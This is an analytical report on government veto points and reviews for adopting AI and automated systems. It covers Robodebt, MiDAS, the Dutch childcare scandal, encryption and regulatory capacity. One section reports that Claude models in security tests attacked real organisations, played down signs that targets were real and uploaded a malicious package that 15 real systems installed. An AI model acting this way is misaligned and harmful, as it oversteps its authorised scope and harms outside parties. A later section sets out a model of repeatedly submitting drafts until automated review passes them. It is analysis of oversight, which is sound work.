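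Real reviews miss some faulty systems. If a year-long review catches a faulty system with probability *d* and never rejects a sound one, waiting is worth 200 + 120*d*, which beats adopting now only if the review catches more than two-thirds of faulty systems. A three-month review gives up much less of the gains from adoption, so it is worth 260 + 120*d* and beats adopting now if it catches more than one faulty system in six. A short review can therefore be worthwhile even if it misses most faulty systems. Reviews can also wrongly reject sound systems, and a year-long review that catches every faulty system is still worse than no review if it rejects more than one sound system in eight.

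The agency could also run the system on only a tenth of its cases in the first year. The expected value would then be 0.8 × 410 − 0.2 × 60 = 316, almost as much as waiting and learning the truth. This works only if the fault shows up in the small sample and someone examines the results before the agency expands the system.

These sums count every loss as the agency's own. In benefit systems, the treasury usually gets the savings while claimants suffer the mistakes. An agency that counted only 100 of every 600 lost would value adopting now at 380 and see no reason to wait. Cancelling can also take longer than a year. If the agency took four years to stop a faulty system, adopting now would be worth −80. The example leaves out anything that rivals or criminals might do while the agency waits.

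### Four systems for catching benefit fraud

The best-documented failures involve automation that is older and simpler than today's AI.

| System | People affected | Main checks | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia, 2015–2019 | About 433,000 people wrongly told they owed money | Legal advice, parliament, the Ombudsman, a tribunal, courts | Officials avoided parliament and misled the Ombudsman, and a court case finally worked |
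| MiDAS, Michigan, 2013–2015 | Roughly 44,000 wrong findings of fraud | Staff review of each case | The agency removed it from most cases |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands, until 2019 | More than 40,000 parents recognised as victims | Lawyers, parliament, courts | They failed for years |
| SyRI, Netherlands, 2014–2020 | No reliable count | A court challenge to the law | It worked, six years after the law took effect |

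Inquiries follow scandals, so cases like these overrepresent checks that failed. When a lawyer privately talks a department out of a bad system, there is little for an inquiry to study. The cases can therefore show how checks fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often checks fail.

### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services used tax records to look for benefit overpayments. It spread a person's earnings evenly over the fortnights in a period, often a whole year, and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost the job and claimed benefits for six months. Averaging put A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, so the months without work looked like months of undeclared earnings. The department demanded money back unless the person could prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips five years old.

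When approving the final compensation in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) put the unlawful demands at A$1.763 billion or more. The government collected about A$751 million of this from some 381,000 people.

The public inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), shows that lawyers had found the fault before the scheme began. In 2014 in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which based benefits on actual fortnightly income. A paper for ministers in February 2015 said the plan would need legislation. Weeks later, the proposal for Cabinet said it would not, and left out averaging. The Royal Commission thought a bill would certainly have met opposition in parliament. Officials avoided the veto point most likely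 to stop the scheme by presenting it as needing no new law.

They also wasted the chance to start small. The last part of a limited release in 2016 covered about 1,000 people. That September the department began sending 20,000 notices a week, about as many cases as its staff had previously reviewed in a year. Nobody had properly evaluated the 2015 pilots, which showed that only about 40% of people made contact. Most of those who didn't would end up with debts based on averaging.

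After a public outcry, the department paused the scheme in January 2017 while the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, looked into it. A delay like this ought to protect people, but in April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system followed the law, and the department resumed it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015.

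By late January 2017 the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people. If the pause had been permanent, as many as 330,000 of the eventual 433,000 people might have escaped a wrongful demand. The true number is probably somewhat lower, because an earlier manual version had also produced debts.

Other checks revealed the fault to people who did not act on it. Tribunal members cancelled individual debts because averaging could not prove them, but the department corrected those cases and kept using averaging. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, which made them easier to ignore. In August 2018 outside solicitors sent a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, and nobody had it finalised. It took two Federal Court cases in 2019 to change the government's position. The department first tried to end one of them by recalculating the debt to zero, which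 would have avoided a ruling.

The government could refund the money but not undo the rest of the harm. Beach notes many documented deaths connected to Robodebt demands. Ministers had expected a package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but it cost more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

Early explanations of a failed check can be wrong. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a Federal Court of Australia judge approved a first settlement of A$112 million. He saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to call it a "stuff-up". The Royal Commission then obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government. The new evidence led to a further A$475 million in compensation, partly for a claim that officials had misused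 public office.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency had made a similar mistake two years earlier. In October 2013 it introduced MiDAS, a system that could spread a worker's earnings over a three-month period and treat any difference from the worker's weekly reports as possible fraud. The agency sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked. If the person didn't answer within ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud without anyone looking at the case. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, plus interest. A federal appeals court described this process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), when it let claimants sue over the lack of a fair hearing.

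The agency later reviewed its findings and concluded that 85% of the 40,195 made by the system alone were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap is not an exact measure of how much human review helped. Still, the 44% error rate shows that involving a person was far from enough to prevent wrong findings. The agency stopped making fully automatic findings in 2015, after claimants and a trade union had sued. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that victims could claim damages, and the state settled for $20 million.

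One party held the governorship and both legislative chambers throughout, but the Dutch childcare scandal suggests that more veto players would not have helped.

### The Dutch childcare scandal and SyRI

Dutch parents receive a benefit that covers part of their childcare costs and pay the rest themselves. For years, if parents could not show they had paid their full share, the tax authority made them repay the entire benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. It also used a risk model to choose which applications to inspect. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had unlawfully used applicants' nationality as a risk indicator.

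A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in its report of December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. The committee blamed parliament and the courts as well as ministers and officials. Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser at the tax authority, had written in March 2017 that the authority had acted wrongly towards one group of parents and should compensate them, but managers set her advice aside. That August the national ombudsman also called for compensation. The highest court for benefit disputes upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019, when it ruled that the law had allowed a milder reading.

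This happened under coalition governments. Two parties governed from 2012 to 2017 and needed opposition votes to pass new laws because they had no majority in the upper house. Four parties governed after that. The country had plenty of veto players, but most of them wanted to be tough on fraud, especially after reports in 2013 that Bulgarian gangs had cheated the benefits system. An extra veto player who agrees with the others adds no scrutiny, so an assessor would do better to look for a party, court or official with a reason to object than to count those with the power to object.

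SyRI, another Dutch system, shows a check that worked. A law in force since 2014 let agencies combine records on work, taxes, debts and housing to flag people who might be committing fraud. Civil rights groups and a trade union sued in 2018. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had kept the risk model secret, so neither the people it flagged nor the court could examine how it worked. The government did not appeal.

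The court could stop the whole system at once, which neither the Australian tribunal nor the Dutch ombudsman could do. But the ruling does not show how many people it protected. The government had used SyRI in only a few places, and the court did not find that any particular person had suffered from a false alarm. The data protection authority and the government's legal advisers had criticised the plans before the law took effect, and if lawmakers had acted on those objections, nobody would have needed to wait for a court.

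### AI models that attacked real systems during tests

In 2026 AI models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases, and Anthropic later disclosed a fourth. In each test, the company told a Claude model to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. It also told the model that it had no internet access, which was untrue because someone had set up the test environment wrongly.

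| Model | Incident | Found | Disclosed | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | September | February |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April or later | July | 30 July | Before disclosure |
| Claude Mythos 5 | April or later | July | 30 July | Before disclosure |
| Internal research model | April or later | July | 30 July | Not released |

A government that adopted Opus 4.6 within 30 days of its release, as the Pentagon now aims to do with new models, would have used it for about six months before learning of the January incident. Waiting three months would not have helped, because Anthropic did not yet know about it.

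A short review could have found the open connection, though. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test, and found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic says checking internet access before the tests and watching the logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner. But the quick search missed the January case, which emerged when staff were gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator.

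The models' behaviour was harder to catch. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. It changed its view in September, and now thinks the models played down evidence that their targets were real and took reckless risks to finish the task. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and 15 real systems installed it.

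Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. The company had never run a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the exercise's limits. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. At that rate, three attempts would all miss the fault less than 1% of the time. The company lacked the right test, and another month of running the old ones would probably have found nothing. The risk assessments that some governments require before using an AI system can have the same weakness.

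The models attacked the organisations during testing, so delaying the models' release would not have protected those organisations. Protecting them required a veto point before the tests, where someone could refuse to start until the team had confirmed that the environment was sealed. Even this check would not cover every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had given it internet access on purpose.

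### Officials who can refuse

The danger discussed so far is a faulty system. A system that works perfectly can also be dangerous if a government wants to use it for a bad purpose, such as finding reasons to investigate its opponents. In that case, the protection comes from officials who can refuse to take part.

A leader who wants to turn an agency against opponents usually needs help from many people. Suppose an order needs 20 officials, and each is 90% likely to go along quietly. The chance that all 20 do is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If software does most of the work and the order needs only two officials, the chance rises to 81%. In practice the gap would be smaller, because officials influence one another and a leader can replace those who refuse.

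The benefit scandals give this argument limited support. Palmen's warning did not stop the Dutch repayments, though it later helped to show that the tax authority had known of the problem. An official's power to refuse also protects people only if the official is willing to use it, and in Australia the Royal Commission was struck by "the lengths to which public servants were prepared to go to oblige ministers".

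### How a later government could exploit automated review

*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) describes a subtler danger. Because AI models give uncertain answers, a government that wants to rely on them in official decisions has to add fixed criteria, thresholds and records, so that each proposed action either passes review or gets flagged. This makes open lawbreaking easier to detect, but a later government inherits the same review and can submit one draft after another until something harmful passes. Peterson calls the boundary between passing and being flagged the "alignment surface". A stable boundary is easier to learn, and lessons from one agency may work in another.

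In the model, the chance that an abusive government succeeds in weakening the checks on its power is

*F* = 1 − (1 − *F*₀) × e^(−*μ*), where *μ* = *μ*₀ + *η* × *x* × *s*

Here *F*₀ is the chance that open abuse succeeds, *x* is the share of government work that goes through the automated process, and *s* is how standardised that process is. The parameter *η* is higher when safeguards against repeated attempts are weaker, and *μ*₀ covers lawful-looking abuse that does not depend on the automated process. The chance that lawful-looking abuse succeeds is 1 − e^(−*μ*).

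The figures below are invented to show how this works. In them, *μ*₀ is zero, and *η* × *x* is 0.04 for a small automated process and 0.4 for a large one.

| Standardisation (*s*) | Open abuse succeeds | Either kind succeeds, small process | Either kind succeeds, large process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 12% | 26% |
| 1 | 5% | 9% | 36% |

Standardising review keeps reducing the danger as it increases if the process is small. If the process is large, the danger falls at first but then rises above its starting level, because there is little open abuse left to prevent while abuse that looks lawful keeps getting easier.

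The risk comes from giving insiders quick, reusable feedback on what will pass. Records that let courts and auditors see what happened reduce that risk, so Peterson does not conclude that governments should keep fewer of them. Peterson's remedies include limiting how many versions political leaders can submit, separating the people who review decisions from those who carry them out, and making appeals fast enough to reverse an abuse before it takes hold. These are easier to build in from the start, since later governments may repair only part of a system that public services already depend on.

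The model describes what could happen and is not evidence that it has. It assumes that standardisation makes lawful-looking abuse easier, and Peterson accepts that the result could disappear if clearer rules removed enough of the grey area. Robodebt also suggests that standardisation can make abuse harder. Officials got the scheme past Cabinet by leaving out legal advice, and a more rigid procedure would have made that harder to do. The Royal Commission recommended that proposals to Cabinet include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since made the recommended changes to the budget process.

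### Checks that shield bad practice

The power to refuse protects whatever its holder wants to protect. Before 1965, many voter registrars in the American South used their discretion over literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. The Voting Rights Act protected people's rights by taking that discretion away from local officials. It suspended the tests and allowed federal examiners to register voters. Veto points in the legislature did similar damage. The House of Representatives passed a bill against lynching in 1922, but southern senators blocked it by refusing to end debate, and Congress did not make lynching a federal hate crime until 2022.

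These examples limit the case for officials who can refuse orders, but don't defeat it. A refusal protects people from abuse when the order is worse than the practice it would replace, but prolongs abuse when the existing practice is abusive. An assessor therefore has to examine how an agency treats people now, including any bias in decisions its staff make by hand, before counting a blocked AI system as a success.

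A check can also shield a bad practice by approving it. Australian ministers cited the Ombudsman's April 2017 report as proof that Robodebt was lawful whenever journalists, academics or opposition politicians challenged the scheme. Until the court cases of 2019, the report probably made the scheme harder to attack than if the Ombudsman had never investigated. An approval is good evidence that a system is safe only if the reviewers saw the important documents and could have said no.

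## Judging when delay leaves a state exposed

While an agency reviews a system or a parliament argues over a bill, armies, criminals and companies elsewhere go on using AI. A slow state can be harmed by this in four ways. Each needs its own evidence, because a government may be exposed to one but not another.

| Exposure to | How lateness could do harm | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
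| Military rivals | A rival plans, finds targets or repairs equipment faster | Forces that adopted AI early do no better in exercises or wars than similar forces that waited |
| Cyberattack | Attackers use new tools or discoveries before an agency repairs its systems | Slow agencies suffer no more break-ins than similar quick ones |
| Companies the state can't supervise | Regulators can't check what AI developers tell them | Regulators with few AI tools or experts catch violations as early as well-equipped ones |
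| A hurried catch-up | A crisis makes agencies adopt all at once what they could have tested gradually | Agencies that start late adopt no faster in a crisis, or make no more mistakes |

Even good evidence of harm counts against veto points only if they caused the delay. For example, an army with no money for AI would be just as exposed without reviewers.

### How far behind a late agency falls

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of AI models into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an agency whose model is 18 months behind the best is about 21 points behind, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

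An agency's lag also grows after it installs a model, because newer ones keep coming out. If it picks the best model available when it applies for approval, then

*average lag = approval time + half the time between replacements*

| Approval time | Agency replaces its model | Average lag | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Every 2 years | 19 months | 22 |
| 1 month | Every 2 years | 13 months | 15 |
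| 7 months | Every year | 13 months | 15 |
| 1 month | Every year | 7 months | 8 |

Replacing the model every year instead of every two years helps as much as cutting approval time from seven months to one. An assessor who looks only at approvals could miss a long contract that does just as much harm.

Points on the index don't measure danger. An old model may still sort letters well, and two armies that are both 18 months behind are level with each other. But a criminal who subscribes to a new model on the day of its release has no lag, so the same delay can matter much more for cyber defence than for a military balance. If progress sped up to 20 points a year, the gap from an 18-month delay would also widen to 30 points.

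### Rival armies

A military that adopts AI late is in danger only if a rival adopts it earlier and fights better as a result. US forces produced roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran campaign with Claude's help, which suggests that AI can speed up planning. It doesn't show whether the targets were the right ones, or how the campaign would have gone without AI. We can learn more from older wars about how political institutions affect military change.

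In *Political Institutions and Military Change* (1994), Deborah Avant asked why some armies adapt to guerrilla war and others don't. The British army changed its methods in the Boer War and again in Malaya after 1948. The US Army in Vietnam largely kept to the large units and heavy firepower it had prepared for a war in Europe, although President Kennedy had pressed it to change. Avant argues that British officers answered to a united cabinet and expected it to reward those who adapted, while American officers answered to both a president and Congress and could use one against the other. Her account supports the idea that more veto players make an army harder to redirect, but the evidence comes from only three wars, which differed in scale, terrain and the outside help the guerrillas received.

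Michael Horowitz, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), puts more weight on the armed forces themselves. He argues that a military innovation spreads slowly if it costs a lot or forces an organisation to change how it works. Britain had the first true aircraft carrier in 1918, but the American and Japanese navies had overtaken the British navy by the Second World War. One common explanation is that the Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft for most of the interwar period, which gave another service a say over naval aviation.

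If Horowitz is right, the date on which an army buys AI is a poor guide to its strength. Officers can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, but a system that changes who chooses targets and how fast they choose them requires new training and new chains of command. An assessor should look for exercises in which units have changed their methods, and treat the number of AI licences as weak evidence.

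Adopting AI early can also leave a state exposed. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns in *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) that other countries may see American adoption as a threat and speed up their own.

### The claim that autocracies gain from speed

Enow's *The 30-Day problem*, a student essay published by Oxford's school of government, says that China's government can choose a new AI model for its surveillance system on Monday and have it running nationwide by Friday, but gives no case in which this happened. *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that China can use its autocratic system to spread AI through the economy, and points to a national target of 90% adoption by 2030. That target is only a goal, and it covers much more than the government's own offices.

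Some Chinese agencies have adopted AI very fast. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and several local governments in China had installed it by the end of February. Futian, a district of Shenzhen, announced 70 AI "digital employees" for jobs such as checking documents. Few Western agencies could have approved a new model in that time. By October, though, national regulators were telling counties to reuse computing power and models from higher levels of government instead of building their own, which suggests the rush had led to much duplication.

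The Chinese state can also be slow. The internet company Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, after regulators approved it. Many autocracies held back the internet in a similar way.

Enow argues that such speed has drawbacks, because nobody independent can challenge a bad system, and says that false alarms from China's COVID-19 apps trapped millions in lockdowns. A better-documented case involved deliberate misuse. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou turned the health codes of 1,317 bank customers red, which restricted their movement and kept them from protesting over frozen savings. Whether a quick rollout counts as a gain therefore depends on whether the goal is the rulers' power or the population's safety.

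The evidence supports only the narrow claim that China's government can start quickly on things its leaders want. To show a lasting advantage, a researcher would have to follow similar services in China and a democracy from the decision to start until a year after launch, then count how many still worked and how many errors people had gotten corrected.

### Old encryption keys

RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on a large number that is the product of two primes. Anyone who can find the primes can break the key. Finding them gets harder as the length of the number, measured in bits, increases.

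On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu announced that he had factored an 862-bit number (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit number and published the primes in *RSA-896* (2026). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which means about 1,100 graphics chips were running at once.

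The standard estimate of the work needed to factor a number *N* with the best known method is proportional to

exp[1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)]

By this formula, factoring a 1024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as factoring the 896-bit number, or roughly 900 GPU-years. An organisation with 10,000 similar chips could do it in about a month, if it could also handle the extra memory. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports Weis's statement that many organisations with large fleets of chips could now break such keys. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November, AI agents at Google DeepMind helped find ways to factor 1024-bit keys, and to forge signatures made with them, with less work. Keys of 2048 bits remain far out of reach of this kind of attack. The monitoring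 site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that factoring one would take about 35 billion times as much work as the September record.

The September records posed little risk to agencies that followed the rules. NIST, the US standards institute, had planned to end the use of 1024-bit keys in 2010, as a reader noted in a comment on the blog post *768-bit Number Factored* (2010). It later let agencies keep signing with them until the end of 2013. The rules therefore gave agencies a margin of more than twelve years. The agencies still exposed are those with forgotten keys in old equipment. To protect themselves, they need only a list of their keys and the authority to replace them, not AI.

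Governments may get less warning of weaknesses in newer encryption keys. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which sets encryption rules for American military and intelligence systems, told the operators of those systems to move faster to "post-quantum" encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reports that AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affect some encryption now in use. US cyber agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Urge Post-Quantum Shift as AI Advances Affect Cryptography* (2026).

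The security developer Matthew Garrett suspects a weakness in P-256, a common type of key that doesn't use RSA. In *What do we do with keys?* (2026), he calculates that Google's plans for its Chrome browser gave the companies that vouch for websites about a week to stop using P-256 keys to do so. He stresses that outsiders don't know whether there is a weakness or, if there is, how serious it is.

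A government agency would struggle to match that pace if it had to buy equipment. Garrett notes that many security chips more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2048-bit RSA, so moving to stronger keys may mean replacing the chip. A slow contract (24 months) followed by an average security approval (7 months) would take 31 months. The agency would go on using the old keys while reviewers examined their replacement, so a review meant to protect its systems could leave one exposed.

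Whether 31 months is too long depends on what the keys protect. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to replace the encryption, and *z* the years until someone can break it. The data is at risk if

*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose an agency's records must stay secret for ten years, replacing its encryption takes five, and attackers will be able to break the old encryption in twelve. Anything the agency sends between the second year and the fifth will become readable before its ten years are up. This assumes that someone is saving the messages now. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA says adversaries already are. For signatures, *x* (the ten years in this example) is usually close to zero, because a forger can't use a key before breaking it.

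Moving early to one new encryption method is only a partial answer. By 1 December a panel of cryptographers had published an initial assessment of Anthropic's findings about lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum methods. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) concludes that readiness depends on being able to switch methods quickly rather than on trusting any one of them. *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (R Street Institute, 2026) points out that the NSA's list of six steps begins with an inventory. An assessor can ask an agency for that inventory and for the date of its last complete key replacement. An agency that has neither is exposed even if it has few veto points.

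### Companies that regulators can't check

Forethought argues that a government with little AI of its own will become unable to oversee those who have more. Companies and their AI systems may act in ways that regulators don't understand, and officials without technical knowledge have to rely on what suppliers tell them. As evidence, it cites findings that private-sector job listings were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and that the Defense Department held 70–90% of federal AI contracts. These figures show a gap in AI use, especially at civilian agencies, but they don't show that it has caused any failure of oversight.

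The break-ins during AI security tests in 2026 show why regulators need access to companies' logs. Anthropic took about seven months to discover its January incident, so a regulator that relied on the company's reports would have learned nothing in that time. Even excellent AI tools would not have helped a regulator that couldn't see the logs. Britain's AI Security Institute has the technical staff but no legal right to demand access. A state can therefore fail to supervise a company because it adopted AI late, legislated late, or both, and buying more AI will not give it the legal right to see the logs.

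Lack of will may keep governments from regulating AI more than lack of competence does. California's legislature passed a detailed safety bill in 2024 without the help of any special government AI, and the governor vetoed it. Britain's government had promised a law and had the votes to pass one. But willing lawmakers still need capable officials. A requirement to test models does little if nobody in government can tell whether a company ran the tests properly. The EU had to postpone its high-risk rules partly because the supporting standards weren't ready.

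A more serious worry is that using AI could make governments less willing to regulate it. Officials who depend on a company's models every day have a reason not to upset that company. There is some evidence of this in Britain, where the business secretary gave possible loss of access to frontier models as a reason not to legislate. Forethought accepts that dependence can weaken oversight, and suggests that Microsoft may already benefit from being a supplier to the US government. Forethought recommends building expertise inside government and separating purchasing decisions from regulatory ones.

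Having several AI suppliers and its own experts would probably help a government supervise AI companies, because it would be harder to pressure than a government with one supplier and no experts. But an agency can adopt AI quickly without gaining either. To judge whether adoption has strengthened or weakened supervision, an assessor could compare how strictly a government treats its AI suppliers with how strictly it treats similar companies it buys nothing from.

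### Catching up in a hurry

Forethought argues that slow adoption now makes a dangerous rush more likely later. An agency that adopts AI gradually has time to train staff, test systems and add safeguards. One that waits still faces growing pressure to automate, and in a crisis it may adopt many systems at once and with less care. By then AI models may be more capable and harder to control, and fewer companies may be selling them, leaving the government with less bargaining power. Friction produces a similar pattern in public spending, with long periods of little change followed by sudden jumps.

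In a hypothetical example, two agencies each have ten processes they could automate. Automating a process carefully carries a 5% chance of serious failure, and rushing it carries a 20% chance. One agency carefully automates two processes a year, while the other waits. If a crisis after three years forces both to finish at once, the first must rush four processes and the second must rush all ten.

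| | Expected failures if the crisis comes | Expected failures if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Automates two a year | 6 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.20 = 1.1 | 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 |
| Waits | 10 × 0.20 = 2.0 | 0 |

If we count only failures, gradual adoption is safer only when the chance of such a crisis is above 36%. If rushed work failed just 10% of the time, the threshold would rise to 62%. Counting the benefits of automation or any failures of the old manual processes would lower both thresholds. Someone who accepts Forethought's reasoning could still prefer to wait if they thought a crisis unlikely.

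Forethought offers little evidence that crises push agencies into using AI. A spectacular AI failure would more likely put officials off the technology, but a crisis unrelated to AI might push them towards it. For example, a foreign intelligence service might break into old government computers, or a recession might bring an office more claims than it can process.

In a similar case, California's unemployment agency entered the pandemic with outdated computer systems, and fraud surged along with claims. At the end of 2020 it used a contractor's fraud-detection software to check existing claims and stopped payment on about 1.1 million of them. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office later reported that about 600,000 were legitimate. Forethought's argument would predict this, but one case can't show that earlier modernisation would have prevented the mistake. Michigan and Australia made comparable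 errors without any emergency, so a government can rush whether or not it has delayed.

Gradual adoption also has risks, as Forethought acknowledges. It may make officials careless about AI's dangers or eager to automate more than they can safely manage. A useful test would be to follow agencies through the next emergency. If those with more AI experience add systems just as hastily and make as many mistakes as those with less, earlier adoption did not protect them.

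### Slow governments in simulation games

No government has yet faced the most advanced AI that researchers imagine, so some of them use role-playing games to explore what might happen. In Intelligence Rising, players act as the governments of the United States and China and as companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators observed in 43 games between 2020 and 2024.

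Government teams were usually slow, dealing with problems the last generation of AI had caused, such as misinformation, while companies were already working on systems that could automate much of the economy. When governments did act early on safety, they sometimes shifted their attention elsewhere in later turns. Global stability might start at 7 out of 10 and fall to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it finishing first.

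These results can't confirm that slow governments are in danger, because the designers wrote the game's rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The rules also made it harder for the American team to take over an AI company, by adding a check for opposition in Congress. China's team found a takeover easier, but that result partly reflects what the designers already believed about the two countries.

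The evidence has other weaknesses. The three facilitators also designed the game and helped write the study, and they filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players were young, well educated and from Europe or North America, so their portrayal of China as the steadier government is weak evidence of how Chinese leaders would behave.

Government teams tended to react late, even though each was a few people around a table who could agree on most policies in minutes. This result is harder to attribute to the rules, and it suggests that limited attention and imagination can slow a government even when nobody has a veto. The evidence is only suggestive, because players have little time and no civil service to warn them.

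### Buying late

A late adopter may gain by letting others discover which systems work, but it needs to be ready to use what it buys. French and German engineers led the early development of the car, but the United States created the mass market, as CSIS recounts. It did so with assembly lines, higher wages and new roads rather than by waiting for Europeans to perfect the product.

A government that waits also needs someone else to publish results. Other countries can, for example, read the mixed results of Britain's Copilot trials before buying. But the OECD's survey showed that such studies are rare, so a country that waits for proof may find that nobody is collecting the evidence it needs.

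Proof can also go out of date. If a trial takes a year and the supplier replaces the model every six months, the published results will describe a model two versions old. Results about a payroll system or an encryption method stay valid longer than results about a chatbot. For fast-changing tools, an agency can test a new model on its own past cases within weeks, but only if it has already collected the cases and trained someone to judge the answers.

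## Deciding which veto points to keep, speed up or remove

A government that wants faster approvals has to examine its veto points one at a time. A duplicate form and the only legal check on a benefits system may each take two months. The government could drop the form without harming anyone, but rushing the legal check might harm thousands of people.

### Five questions for each veto point

1. What harm does the check look for? If nobody who runs it can name one, remove it.
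2. Does anyone else look for the same harm? If so, keep the reviewer with better information and more power to refuse.
3. Can the agency undo the harm? If it can do so quickly and fully, let the system start and check it in use. If it can't, check first.
4. How long does the check take, and how much of that is waiting? If files mostly sit in a queue, add reviewers before cutting any tests.
5. Do people already avoid the check? If so, either close the way around it or offer something they will use.

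One way to answer the first question is to list the projects the check has recently stopped or changed. An empty list doesn't prove the check is useless, because teams may drop bad ideas when they expect a refusal, as Swiss officials did with compulsory health insurance.

Two reviewers who each catch 70% of faulty systems will together catch 91% if they work independently. If the second only repeats the first one's tests, they will still catch 70%, so the second review adds delay without catching more faulty systems.

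### Sorting systems by risk

Canada's federal government decides what approval an automated decision system needs by how much harm it could do. Departments fill in a questionnaire that rates each system from level I to level IV. Under the government's draft guidance, *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, level I systems need no approval, while level II and III systems need approval from a central review board. Level IV systems also need specific authority from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires outside experts to review systems at level II and above.

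The weakness of sorting is that project teams gain by choosing a low level. American agencies had to make "high-impact" systems comply with White House rules by April 2026, and some relabelled systems instead. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that fell short, but it now lists only one use as high-impact, a tool that removes personal details from documents. Agencies may also waive individual checks, but they have little need to if they can relabel a system. The only waiver FedScoop described was for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

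Sorting systems by risk works better if someone outside the project sets the risk level and later rechecks a sample of the systems marked low-risk. Sorting can also speed up adoption where officials are unsure which rules apply. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* argues that agencies are delaying AI agents, which can act on their own, because the agencies lack clear security guidance. It recommends lighter protections for routine office work than for defence.

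### Reviews side by side, and silence as consent

Britain's medicines regulator and research ethics committees now review drug trials together, from a single application. In their pilot, they reported that this could halve approval times and allow trials to recruit their first patient 40 days sooner. But by 2023 the regulator had built up a backlog of trial applications. Running reviews together shortens the wait only if each office has enough staff. It also wastes work. For example, if lawyers reject three projects in ten, the security team will have tested those three for nothing. So a quick review that often ends in refusal should still come first.

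A deadline after which silence counts as consent shifts the burden of delay to the reviewer. American drug trials can begin 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives an application, unless it orders a hold. Two of its officials, Lapteva and Pariser, found that the agency put about 9% of one year's new applications on hold, so the deadline had not stopped reviewers from objecting. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*, the EU's AI Act has a similar rule for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions. A test counts as approved if the national authority has not answered within 30 days, unless national law doesn't recognise approval by silence.

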